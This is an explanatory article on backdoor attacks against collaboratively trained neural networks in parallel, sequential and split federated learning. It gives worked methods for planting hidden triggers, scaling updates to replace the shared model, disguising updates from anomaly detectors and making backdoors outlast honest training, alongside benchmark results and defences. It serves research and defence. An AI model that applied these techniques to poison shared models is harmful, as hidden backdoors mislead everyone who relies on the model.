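# Backdoor attacks and defences in sequential and split distributed training of neural networks

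## Training a shared model in parallel, in turn or in parts, and what a backdoor is

Collaborative training methods let several parties train one neural network while each keeps its data to itself. They are useful to hospitals, because law and ethics limit what hospitals may do with patient records, and to companies whose customers keep private photographs and messages on their phones. Because each party does its share of the training out of sight of the others, a dishonest party can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

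A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the layers, of which there are often millions. To train the network, a computer runs examples with known answers, called labels, through the layers and measures the error with a loss function. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, a process called backpropagation, to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. A training step updates the parameters once using a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through all of a party's examples.

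Suppose several companies that run cars with cameras want to train a shared classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. None of them will give its photographs to the others. Each company is a client, meaning that it holds private training data and trains the shared model, or part of it, on that data.

### In parallel

In parallel federated learning, every client trains a full copy of the model at the same time, and a server combines the results, usually by federated averaging. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method with mobile phones in mind.

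A round begins when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client takes this as its base model, trains it for a few epochs on its own labelled photographs and sends the resulting parameters back. The photographs and the labels stay where they are. The server then averages the returned models, parameter by parameter, and gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

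$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. A client's update is its trained parameters minus those of its base model. Since the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one and all the clients started from the same model $w_t$, the new model also equals $w_t$ plus the weighted average of their updates. The shared starting point also lets a server compare the updates in a round to find outliers, and much of the work on defences depends on this comparison.

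The common starting point also matters for training. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate data and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones.

Clients' data usually differ. For example, one company drives in cities and photographs mostly stop signs, while another drives on highways and photographs hardly any. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and a model that fits one client's data may fit the whole population badly.

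### In turn

Sequential federated learning does away with the averaging. The first client trains the model and passes it to the second, which trains it further and passes it on, until every client has had a turn. One turn for every client makes a pass, and training usually takes many passes. With $M$ clients, each taking $K$ training steps per turn, the rule in Li and Lyu (2025), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, is that client $m$ starts from whatever client $m-1$ finished with:

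$$x_{m,0} = x_{m-1,K}$$

The model at the end of a pass is the last client's model. During its turn, each client holds all of the parameters, along with its own data and labels. Clients send each other only the model, and a server is not required. Each update in a pass starts from a different model.

The method came from medical imaging, where it is called cyclic weight transfer. Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, divided photographs of retinas among four simulated hospitals, with 1,500 patients each, and trained a network to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. A network trained at a single hospital reached 56.3% accuracy on average, while one trained on all the data pooled together reached 78.7%. A single pass, in which each hospital trained the model until it stopped improving and then handed it on, gave 68.1%. Repeated passes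 with turns of one epoch gave 77.3%. This was an easy case, though, because the researchers assigned patients to the hospitals at random, with equal shares of sick and healthy.

Why would anyone train in turn when parallel training exists? One reason is that hospitals may not want to pay for a central server, or to depend on one. The other is that sequential training can cope better with non-IID data, which sounds wrong, and Li and Lyu call their own result counterintuitive. They derived upper bounds on how far the loss can still be from its minimum after $R$ rounds, where a sequential round is one pass. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) the part of the bound that comes from differences between clients is, up to constants and logarithms,

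$$\frac{L\zeta_*^2}{\mu^2 R^2} \ \text{ in parallel, and } \ \frac{L\zeta_*^2}{\mu^2 M R^2} \ \text{ in turn.}$$

The quantity $\zeta_*^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ at the best shared model, while $L$ and $\mu$ bound the loss's curvature from above and below. With ten clients, the sequential term is ten times smaller. The losses of real neural networks are not convex, so the advantage shrinks to the cube root of $M$, and no matching lower bound shows that the comparison is tight.

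Their experimental results were consistent with this. They spread the data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, over 500 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When each client had photographs of only one class, sequential training reached 81.05% accuracy and parallel training reached 73.84%. When each client had five classes, the results were much closer, at 84.73% for sequential training and 83.47% for parallel training.

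The comparison is in rounds, and a round takes much longer when clients have to wait for one another. In theory, parallel training can also do better when clients' data hardly differ. Other researchers have had worse results with taking turns. Mayer, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, saw catastrophic forgetting on non-IID data, meaning that later turns overwrote what earlier ones had taught the model, and *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* names differences between clients as the main difficulty for cyclic weight transfer. The length of a turn probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and Lyu's clients took five training steps each, in an order that changed at random with every pass, so no client had long to pull the model towards its own data.

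### In parts

Both arrangements require each client to train the whole network, which may be too much for a phone or a small clinic. Split learning divides the network into pieces and leaves most of the computation to a server. Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced the two-part form in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. The client holds the first few layers, the photographs and the labels, while the server holds the remaining layers.

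In one training step, the client runs a batch of photographs through its layers and sends the server the labels and the output at the cut, but not the photographs themselves. The intermediate outputs are called activations, though some papers call them smashed data or embeddings. The server runs the activations through its own layers, computes the loss, backpropagates to the cut and adjusts its parameters. It then sends the gradient at the cut to the client, which finishes the backpropagation and adjusts its own layers. By the chain rule, the result is identical to ordinary training on one machine.

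That is a problem when the label is a patient's diagnosis. Gupta and Raskar therefore also described a form that bends the network round so that its last layers return to the client, and Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, named it the U-shaped configuration. The client now holds the head (the first layers) and the tail (the last ones), and the server holds the backbone between them. One training step takes four messages:

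1. The client runs a batch through the head and sends the activations to the server.
2. The server runs them through the backbone and sends the new activations back.
3. The client runs those through the tail, compares the output with its labels, computes the loss and adjusts the tail. It sends the server the gradient at the second cut.
4. The server backpropagates through the backbone, adjusts it, and sends the client the gradient at the first cut, with which the client adjusts the head.

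Data and labels both stay with the client. Each client also does much less computation than in federated learning. Vepakomma and colleagues report that, with 100 clients training an image network called VGG, each client needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning.

With more than one client, split learning is usually sequential as well. In Gupta and Raskar's scheme, a client first fetches the client-side parameters from whichever client trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file on a server. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), a defence for split learning, uses a U-shaped version in which each client passes its head and tail to the next, while the server keeps the backbone from turn to turn. A client can therefore inspect the head and tail it inherits but not the backbone, and the server can inspect only the backbone.

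Taking turns and splitting the network do not always go together. In cyclic weight transfer, clients take turns training the whole network. Split federated learning, a variant described in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), divides the network but lets clients train their parts at the same time, then combines those parts as in federated learning. *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) includes an in-between case, split learning in which clients alternate after every small batch instead of after a whole turn.

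In the setups described so far, each client holds complete records, such as a photograph with its label, and clients differ only in which records they hold. This is horizontal partitioning. In vertical partitioning, clients hold different information about the same records. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop that share customers and want a joint credit score. In a medical example from Vepakomma and colleagues, a radiology centre runs its scans through one partial network, and a pathology centre runs its test results for the same patients through another. The two sets of activations are joined end to end and sent to a server that holds the rest of the model. Every training step needs all the clients at once, so they don't take turns. A client may have no labels, and a dishonest client can alter only its own part of each record.

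### What a backdoor is

The road-sign classifier comes from *BadNets* (2017), the paper that made backdoors in neural networks widely known. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg acted as a dishonest contractor who trains a network for a customer. They copied photographs of US road signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each copied sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together, so it learned to classify ordinary signs but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

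The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs it scored 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

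A customer who tests such a network on a private set of ordinary photographs will accept it, since none of them contains the square. This is the difference from untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. A client that sends random parameters to the server may ruin the road-sign classifier, but anyone who measures its accuracy will notice. (Readers of the literature should watch the word "Byzantine". In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) a Byzantine attack is one that degrades performance, as opposed to a backdoor, while *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "Byzantine clients" for those that tamper directly with what they send.)

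Label flipping is closer to a backdoor and easy to confuse with one. The attacker relabels stop signs as speed-limit signs but adds no square. If the attack works, the model misclassifies ordinary stop signs, so a test on them exposes it. In an earlier attack on collaborative training, poisoning 10% of the data was enough to get one class misclassified 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that a validation set would have revealed this failure, so probably nobody would have deployed the model.

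Adversarial examples also differ from backdoors, because the attacker leaves training alone and searches for a small change to an input that fools the finished model. Gu and colleagues compare these inputs to bugs. An attacker who plants a backdoor does not need to search for a weakness and can choose a trigger that looks innocent on a street, such as a sticker.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, as with the yellow squares, and then training exactly as an honest client would. The attacker can also manipulate the model directly, by changing the training procedure or editing the parameters before sending them. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* rates direct manipulation as the stronger attack, because what the attacker submits need not resemble the result of ordinary training. In split learning, a client or the server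 can also tamper with the activations and gradients that cross the cut.

### Who is dishonest, and what can they do?

A threat model is a paper's statement of its assumptions about the attacker. Two defences with similar results may have been tested against very different attackers, so it helps to check the same few assumptions in each paper.

- Who is dishonest? Usually some of the clients. Sheybani and colleagues assume an honest server on the grounds that its operator has a reputation to lose, while clients may be anonymous phones. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) turns this around and makes the server the attacker. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), a defence for language models, every participant is honest and the attacker is an outsider whose poisoned text the clients collect without knowing it.
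- How many are there, and do they work together? One bad client in a hundred is a different problem from a majority. Sheybani and colleagues let a single attacker control and coordinate several clients. When clients take turns it also matters when the dishonest ones get theirs.
- What do they see? A client in parallel training sees the shared model at the start of each round in which it takes part. In sequential training it sees everything its predecessor did to the parameters, added together. In U-shaped split learning it sees the head, the tail and the messages about its own data, and never the backbone. Papers seldom grant the attacker a view of honest clients' data.
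- What may they change? The outsider in *ProtegoFed* can change data and nothing else. The clients in *ZORRO* can change their data, their training procedure and the head and tail they pass on. The dishonest server in the 2023 study could tamper only with the activations passing through it, and its attempts to plant a backdoor failed.

The attacker usually faces a constraint as well. Sheybani and colleagues require the attack to leave the model about as useful as before, because honest parties who notice something wrong can discard the model and start again.

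The defender normally does not know what the trigger looks like. If the companies knew that it was a yellow square, they could test the model on a few stop signs with yellow squares pasted on. Without knowing this, they would have to guess among a vast number of shapes, colours and positions, and guess the target class too.

### Two measures, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In the road-sign example, the model classified 90.3% of stop signs with a square on them as speed-limit signs. A sensible measurement excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because correctly classifying a speed-limit sign with a square on it would otherwise count as a success. Clean accuracy, which some papers call main task accuracy, is the share of untriggered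 inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it was 89.3% in the road-sign example.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each be misleading on their own. A broken classifier that labels every photograph "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor. A defence that replaces the trained model's parameters with random ones lowers the attack success rate but makes the model useless. The customer who accepted the backdoored network relied on clean accuracy alone, which doesn't reveal a backdoor.

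Average accuracy can also hide larger changes in individual classes. In the yellow-square experiment, overall clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. The sticker also lowers accuracy without any backdoor. Gu and colleagues' network trained without the backdoor scored 90.0% on ordinary signs and 82.0% on signs with the square. A low but non-zero attack success rate therefore means little until someone has tested a model without the backdoor on the same triggered inputs.

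To evaluate a defence, it is useful to compare clean accuracy and attack success rate with and without it. *SecureSplit* (2026) reports experiments on U-shaped split learning with several image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, clean accuracy was 67% and the attack success rate was 94%. SafeSplit, an earlier defence that runs on the server, reduced the attack success rate to 32% and lowered clean accuracy only to 66%. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate from 87% to 27% and clean accuracy from 65% to 60%.

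## How a backdoor enters a model that is averaged from many clients

Suppose ten companies train the road-sign classifier in parallel, and one poisons its photographs with yellow squares so that its copy of the model learns the backdoor. The server averages this copy with those of the nine honest companies, which leaves only about a tenth of the attacker's change. In the next round, the honest companies start from the averaged model, and their training removes most of what remains of that change.

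Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that this naive attack worked only if the server picked the attacker often, and even then slowly. Their form of the averaging rule shows why:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, and $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ sends back. There are $n$ clients, of whom $m$ take part in the round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves. The server multiplies each client's update by $\eta/n$, so with $\eta = n/m$ the new model is the plain average of the $m$ returned models.

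### Replacing the shared model

An attacker who knows this factor can cancel it in advance. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to end up with, and let the attacker be client $m$. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X-G^t\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

The last term is the sum of the honest clients' updates, which the attacker cannot see. Early in training it is large, because the honest clients are all learning the same common patterns. Near convergence their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of their own data, and these roughly cancel. The attacker can then drop the term:

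$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} \approx G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X-G^t\right)$$

In other words, the attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update by $n/\eta$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement.

Suppose that all ten companies take part in every round and that $\eta = 1$. One parameter of the shared model is 0.50, the backdoor requires a value of 0.80, and the nine honest updates to the parameter add up to 0.02. If the attacker sends 0.80, the new value is 0.50 + (0.30 + 0.02)/10 = 0.532, and the backdoor is nearly gone. If the attacker multiplies its change of 0.30 by ten and sends 3.50, the new value is 0.50 + (3.00 + 0.02)/10 = 0.802.

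The factor by which the attacker must scale its update depends on how the server combines the clients' models. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients and takes their plain average, then $\eta$ is 10 and the factor is 10, the number of clients in the round. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server also picked 10 of 100 but used $\eta = 1$, so the shared model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average and the attacker had to scale by 100. When the server weights clients by their number of examples, the factor is the round's total number of examples divided by the attacker's (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020, *Attack of the Tails*).

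In these experiments the trigger was a feature of the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car, and the target class was "bird". One attacker in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, and clean accuracy did not fall. Ordinary data poisoning failed to insert a backdoor in a single round. Over 100 rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. The test was narrow because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three photographs for each backdoor.

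Wang and colleagues point out that model replacement needs a model close to convergence and near-perfect knowledge of a few settings, such as the number of users. Bagdasaryan and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that a scaling factor well below $n/\eta$ still gave a high attack success rate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than slow poisoning over many rounds.

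### Disguise, rare inputs and durability

The attacker's update in the example is ten times as long as it would otherwise be, so a server that inspects individual updates will almost certainly notice it. A server can also clip long updates. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which clipping and a little added noise largely stopped model replacement.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated the problem and built the disguise into training. Their attacker minimises a combined loss,

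$$\mathcal{L}_{model} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

in which the first term measures errors on ordinary and triggered inputs, and the second measures whatever the server's detector looks for, such as distance from the base model. The attacker has to know the detector, but gets help from the honest clients. Their data are non-IID, so their updates already differ a great deal, and a server that rejects everything unusual also rejects the data for which it set up federated learning. Some systems go further and use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. It protects privacy, but it also leaves the server unable to inspect any single client's contribution.

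Honest clients train a backdoor away when their own data contradict it, so a second line of attack, by Wang and colleagues, used inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. They called these inputs edge cases and defined them as having a probability under the normal data distribution that is above zero but at most some small $p$. One of their attacks taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The rare kind of input is itself the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add a sticker. With 0.5 to 1% of clients dishonest, the attacks could plant such backdoors in classifiers of images, handwriting and text, sometimes by data poisoning alone. A backdoor like this affects few people, but it can affect the same few every time, for instance those with an uncommon style of handwriting. Filters meant to catch the attackers also excluded honest clients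 with unusual data.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is vulnerable to backdoors too, and that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so detectors may still work on typical models.

Once the attacker leaves, honest clients' updates can overwrite the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) observes that most of the length of a combined honest update lies in a small number of parameters, so a backdoor that depends on those parameters will soon be lost. The attacker therefore uses the previous round's update to estimate which parameters honest clients will change most, and avoids changing them. The earlier word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had produced a similar effect by accident. In their model, 94% of the parameters were entries for individual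 words, and clients changed only the entries for words in their own text, so backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted well.

Zhang and colleagues measured durability as a lifespan, the time from the attacker's departure until the attack success rate falls below a threshold, usually 50%. On next-word prediction with Reddit posts, the ordinary attack fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin stayed above it for 67. The conditions were hard for the attacker, since clipping was on and at most about 1% of all updates were poisoned. *Chameleon* (2023) also tries to make backdoors last longer, by adapting the poisoned images to ordinary "peer images". It does this with contrastive learning, which controls how similar a network's internal representations of different inputs are.

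Finally, an attacker who controls several clients can use the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020. Each dishonest client trains on one piece of the trigger. For the road signs, four companies might each paste on one quarter of the yellow square, and the attacker would later use the whole square. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack from a single client with the full trigger. DBA became a standard test for new defences.

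### The same attacks under common conditions

By 2025 there were dozens of attacks but no good way to compare them, because papers differed in how non-IID the data were, how many clients the attacker held, and whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server happened to pick them. To fix this, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one benchmark, *BackFed*. They also found errors in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after the image was preprocessed, which a real attacker cannot do. The official code for A3FL, a newer attack, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Neurotoxin's experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing.

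The main comparison used CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients with 10 training per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split by writer among 3,550 clients with 30 training per round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, each with different data, and could act only when the server randomly selected one of them. When selected, a malicious client poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples. The server gave all clients equal weight, so none could gain influence by overstating how much data it had. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, and training then continued without it for another 300.

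The table shows the results with plain averaging and no defence. The attack success rate is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and lifespan is the number of later rounds with a rate above 50%. In A3FL the attackers optimise a small patch against the current shared model, and in IBA they train a second network to generate the trigger.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success rate | FEMNIST: lifespan |
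|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The claim that edge-case backdoors last longer holds on FEMNIST, where they outlived the fixed patch by 150 rounds. Their lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 is only weak evidence against it, because the attack was already weak while it was going on, with an average success rate below 50%.

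IBA comes out as the strongest attack, but part of its score does not come from a planted backdoor. Dao and colleagues noticed that optimised triggers already scored up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. The trigger generator had produced patterns that fool the clean model, so at that stage the attack was an adversarial example. Comparison with an unpoisoned model is therefore even more important here than it was for stickers on stop signs.

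Model replacement did about as well as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had claimed. When the attackers scaled their updates and took part in a single round, the fixed patch reached a 99.4% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, although clipping reduced that to zero. On two language tasks, predicting the next word on Reddit and judging the sentiment of tweets, model replacement over 200 rounds kept the success rate above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, so backdoors do not always fade quickly. But the attacker held 10% of clients, which is a large share (355 clients on FEMNIST), and in the language experiments these clients poisoned all of their examples.

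The durability methods fared less well. Neurotoxin and Chameleon helped less when the dishonest clients each had their own data than when they all trained on the same data, as they had in the original experiments. Clients with different data make different estimates of which parameters are safe to use. Together they change more of the model, including parameters that honest clients also change, and the honest clients then overwrite the backdoor. An attacker who fully controls the clients could copy one dataset to all of them, but the weaker result seems more relevant to hijacked phones that hold their owners' data.

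When the server's learning rate was high, the backdoor entered the shared model quickly but also disappeared quickly once the poisoning stopped. With a low rate, both took longer. Dao and colleagues suggest a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means moving the shared model all the way to the clients' average.

### Does splitting the trigger help?

DBA performed worst in the table, which contradicts Xie and colleagues. Dao and colleagues attribute this to when the attackers take part. In the original experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, and DBA became stronger and more durable when Dao and colleagues did the same. With random client selection, the shared model may get one piece of the trigger in one round and a different piece several rounds later.

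The original claim has a more basic problem, which Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) identified in *SoK* when they reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors. Xie and colleagues had compared four attackers, each holding a piece of the trigger, with one attacker holding the whole trigger, but the four also sent more poisoned updates. None of the nineteen studies compared a split trigger with the full trigger while keeping the number of attackers the same.

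Lian and colleagues ran that comparison in 875 training runs with matched clients, data and selection order. Most runs had 100 clients, ten per round, and up to four attackers. Using four attackers with the full trigger instead of one raised the attack success rate every time, by averages of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers, instead of giving each the full trigger, changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers in both versions had the same chance to tune their training.

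They also repeated Xie and colleagues' design, in which attackers send scaled-up updates one after another. After a hundred honest rounds, attackers using the split trigger retained 8.5 points more than a single attacker who had injected the backdoor once, which reproduced the published advantage. But four attackers who each used the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of that group. The benefit came from making four injections, and the number of attackers made little difference.

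Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. DBA puts them close together in one corner of the image, and with that layout the split trigger ended up 9.6 points behind the full one on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the same pieces to the four corners, the split trigger ended up 16.6 points ahead. They added this experiment after seeing their main results and ran five repetitions per set-up, so it deserves less weight than the finding about the number of attackers. They also tested only patches on images.

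Lian and colleagues tested the pieces of distributed triggers separately and found no model in which the backdoor required all of them, although Dao and colleagues describe a distributed backdoor as one that activates only when every piece is present. In a model trained on the separate pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in a model trained on the full trigger. In the road-sign example, a quarter of the yellow square might be enough, so a defence that stops the whole square could leave a working piece behind. Lian and colleagues also checked fifteen papers that used DBA as a test, and none had looked at single pieces.

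Their experiments may also explain the 0.2% on FEMNIST, where a small network classifies simple greyscale images. On tasks of this kind, the model often failed to learn the split trigger when attackers trained for two epochs per round, but learned it when they trained for four or six.

### Attackers who pull in one direction

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, studied CollaPois, an attack meant to work with very few compromised clients. The attacker pools the data of the clients it controls and trains one backdoored model $X$ in advance. Whenever the server picks one of these clients, that client sends an update that points from the current shared model towards $X$, shortened by a random factor so that the updates do not look identical.

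This attack exploits the differences between honest clients. The more their data differ, the more their updates point in different directions and cancel in the average, while the attackers' updates all point to the same place and add up. Lai and colleagues derived how many clients an attacker needs for the shared model to move towards $X$ in a round, in the worst case where the honest updates pull against it:

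$$\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|N|} \;\ge\; \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}$$

The left side is the attacker's share of all clients. The random factor lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle, in radians, between an honest update and the direction in which the attackers pull the model. With $a=0.9$, $b=1$ and every angle at 60 degrees, the attacker needs about 32% of the clients. At 80 degrees it needs less than 3%. The formula relies on approximations, including a cap that gives all updates the same length, and it is more useful for explaining why scattered updates help the attacker than for predicting what share an attacker would need in a real system.

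In experiments, attack success varied little with how non-IID the clients' data were. It was 83.3% when the data differed most and 79.9% when they were nearly alike. With one training method that tailors models to individual clients, success was slightly higher when the data were more alike. The attack was effective with 1% of clients compromised. Its success rate fell by about 1 percentage point over 40 rounds, while that of model replacement fell by 40 points.

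The attack's effect varied much more between clients than the averages suggest. Lai and colleagues ranked the honest FEMNIST clients by how well the attack worked on each, counting both clean accuracy and attack success. The attack success rate was 98.5% in the top 1% of clients and 31.6% in the bottom half. Some of that gap arises because attack success was part of the ranking. The top 1% also had the mix of labels most similar to the attackers' pooled data, although label mix was not part of the ranking. Their similarity score was 0.95 (1 means identical proportions), compared with 0.85 for the bottom half. The pattern was the same for tweets, with smaller gaps.

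This is a correlation, but it has a plausible explanation. Clients with similar data produce similar updates, so an honest client whose data resemble the attackers' is already pulled roughly towards $X$. With 0.5% of clients compromised and defences in place, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients. A hospital that treats the same kind of patients as the attacker could therefore have a badly compromised model even when the average attack success rate across all hospitals looks tolerable.

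## How a backdoor enters and survives when clients train in turn

Sequential training has no averaging step to dilute a backdoor. When a dishonest company receives the road-sign classifier, it trains it on poisoned photographs and passes on a complete model, which the next company has to start from. In the earlier example, the attacker had to send 3.50 to bring a parameter to about 0.80 after ten models were averaged, but in sequential training it can send 0.80 directly.

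Model replacement therefore has no use here, as Nuding points out in *Federated Machine Learning* (2020), a master's thesis at TU Wien. The attacker can poison its data and then train as an honest client would, without needing to know how many clients there are or how a server weights them.

Catastrophic forgetting works against the attacker. *Cyclical Weight Consolidation* (Song, Wang and Wang, 2024) attributes the unstable accuracy of sequential training on non-IID data to this forgetting. Training by later honest clients can also overwrite a backdoor, because the model learned it from an earlier client.

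### A simple model of forgetting

Suppose each honest turn leaves a fraction $r$ of the attacker's change to the model. After $n$ honest turns, $r^n$ of the change remains. With $r = 0.9$ and nine honest clients, that is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, or 39%. Averaging over ten clients cuts an unscaled change to 10% in one step, while forgetting at this rate takes 22 honest turns to reach that level.

But an attacker usually gets a turn in every pass. If it restores the whole change each time, the amount left in the model swings between 100% just after its turn and 39% just before its next one. In parallel training, a repeated attack builds up. Let $x$ be the fraction of the change in the shared model at the start of a round. The attacker sends back a model with the whole change and the nine honest clients each send back $0.9x$, so the average is $0.1 + 0.81x$. Over repeated rounds, this settles at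 about 53%, which is above the sequential model's low of 39% but well below its peak of 100%.

All of this assumes that every honest turn removes the same proportion, which is doubtful. Call the planted change $\delta$, and suppose that near its minimum the honest clients' loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$ when the change is present. The gradient is then $h\delta$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\delta$ by $1-\eta h$, and a turn of $K$ steps leaves

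$$r = (1-\eta h)^K$$

With $\eta h = 0.001$, a turn of 105 steps leaves 90% of the change. But $h$ measures how much the change hurts the model on honest clients' data, which rarely contain the trigger. If no honest photograph has a yellow square and the change affects nothing else, $h$ is close to zero, $r$ is close to one and the backdoor hardly fades. If a backdoor also spoils ordinary predictions, honest training will quickly remove the part of the change that does so, but the rest may stay.

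The attack success rate need not shrink in proportion to $\delta$ either. A classifier's prediction changes only when a different class gets the highest score, so a backdoor could keep working as $\delta$ shrinks and then stop suddenly.

Evidence from parallel training also suggests that backdoors fade at different rates. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, CollaPois faded far more slowly than model replacement. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) gives the attacker's data as one reason. When clients' data are non-IID, an attacker with only a few clients may hold unrepresentative data, and later rounds then easily overwrite its updates.

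### One attacker among the traffic signs

In a thesis, Nuding directly compared sequential and parallel training, and at the time knew of no earlier work on backdoors in sequential training. The figures that follow come from the thesis, not from the later paper on the same subject, *Data Poisoning in Sequential and Parallel Federated Learning* (Nuding and Mayer, 2022).

The traffic-sign experiments used a German collection of more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a green square covering about 1% of the image, placed at random near the centre. In the tests of turn order, one attacker joined 4, 9 or 19 honest clients. All clients had equal amounts of data, and all of the attacker's photographs had the square and the attacker's label. Training lasted 100 passes. Nuding tested the model twice in each pass, once at the handover between the honest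 clients and the attacker and once at the end.

By the end, the attack success rate and clean accuracy were both above 95%. This held for attacker shares from 5% to 20% of the clients, whether the attackers trained first or last.

With four honest clients and the attacker last, the backdoor in the early passes worked right after the attacker's turn, but the next four honest turns removed much of it. It took more than 50 passes for the backdoor's success rate to stay at 80% through the honest turns. Clean accuracy reached 80% after about 20 passes when measured just after the honest turns, but only after about 75 when measured just after the attacker's turn.

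When the attacker trained first, the results at the end of each pass were reversed. Clean accuracy reached 80% after about 20 passes, and the backdoor took about 45.

The two orders are almost the same experiment. Once the model is circulating in a ring, four honest turns follow every attack in both. The only lasting difference is whether a pass, and so the training, ends just after the attacker's turn or just before it. So "more than 50 passes" and "about 45" are two measurements of the same thing, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much such numbers vary from run to run.

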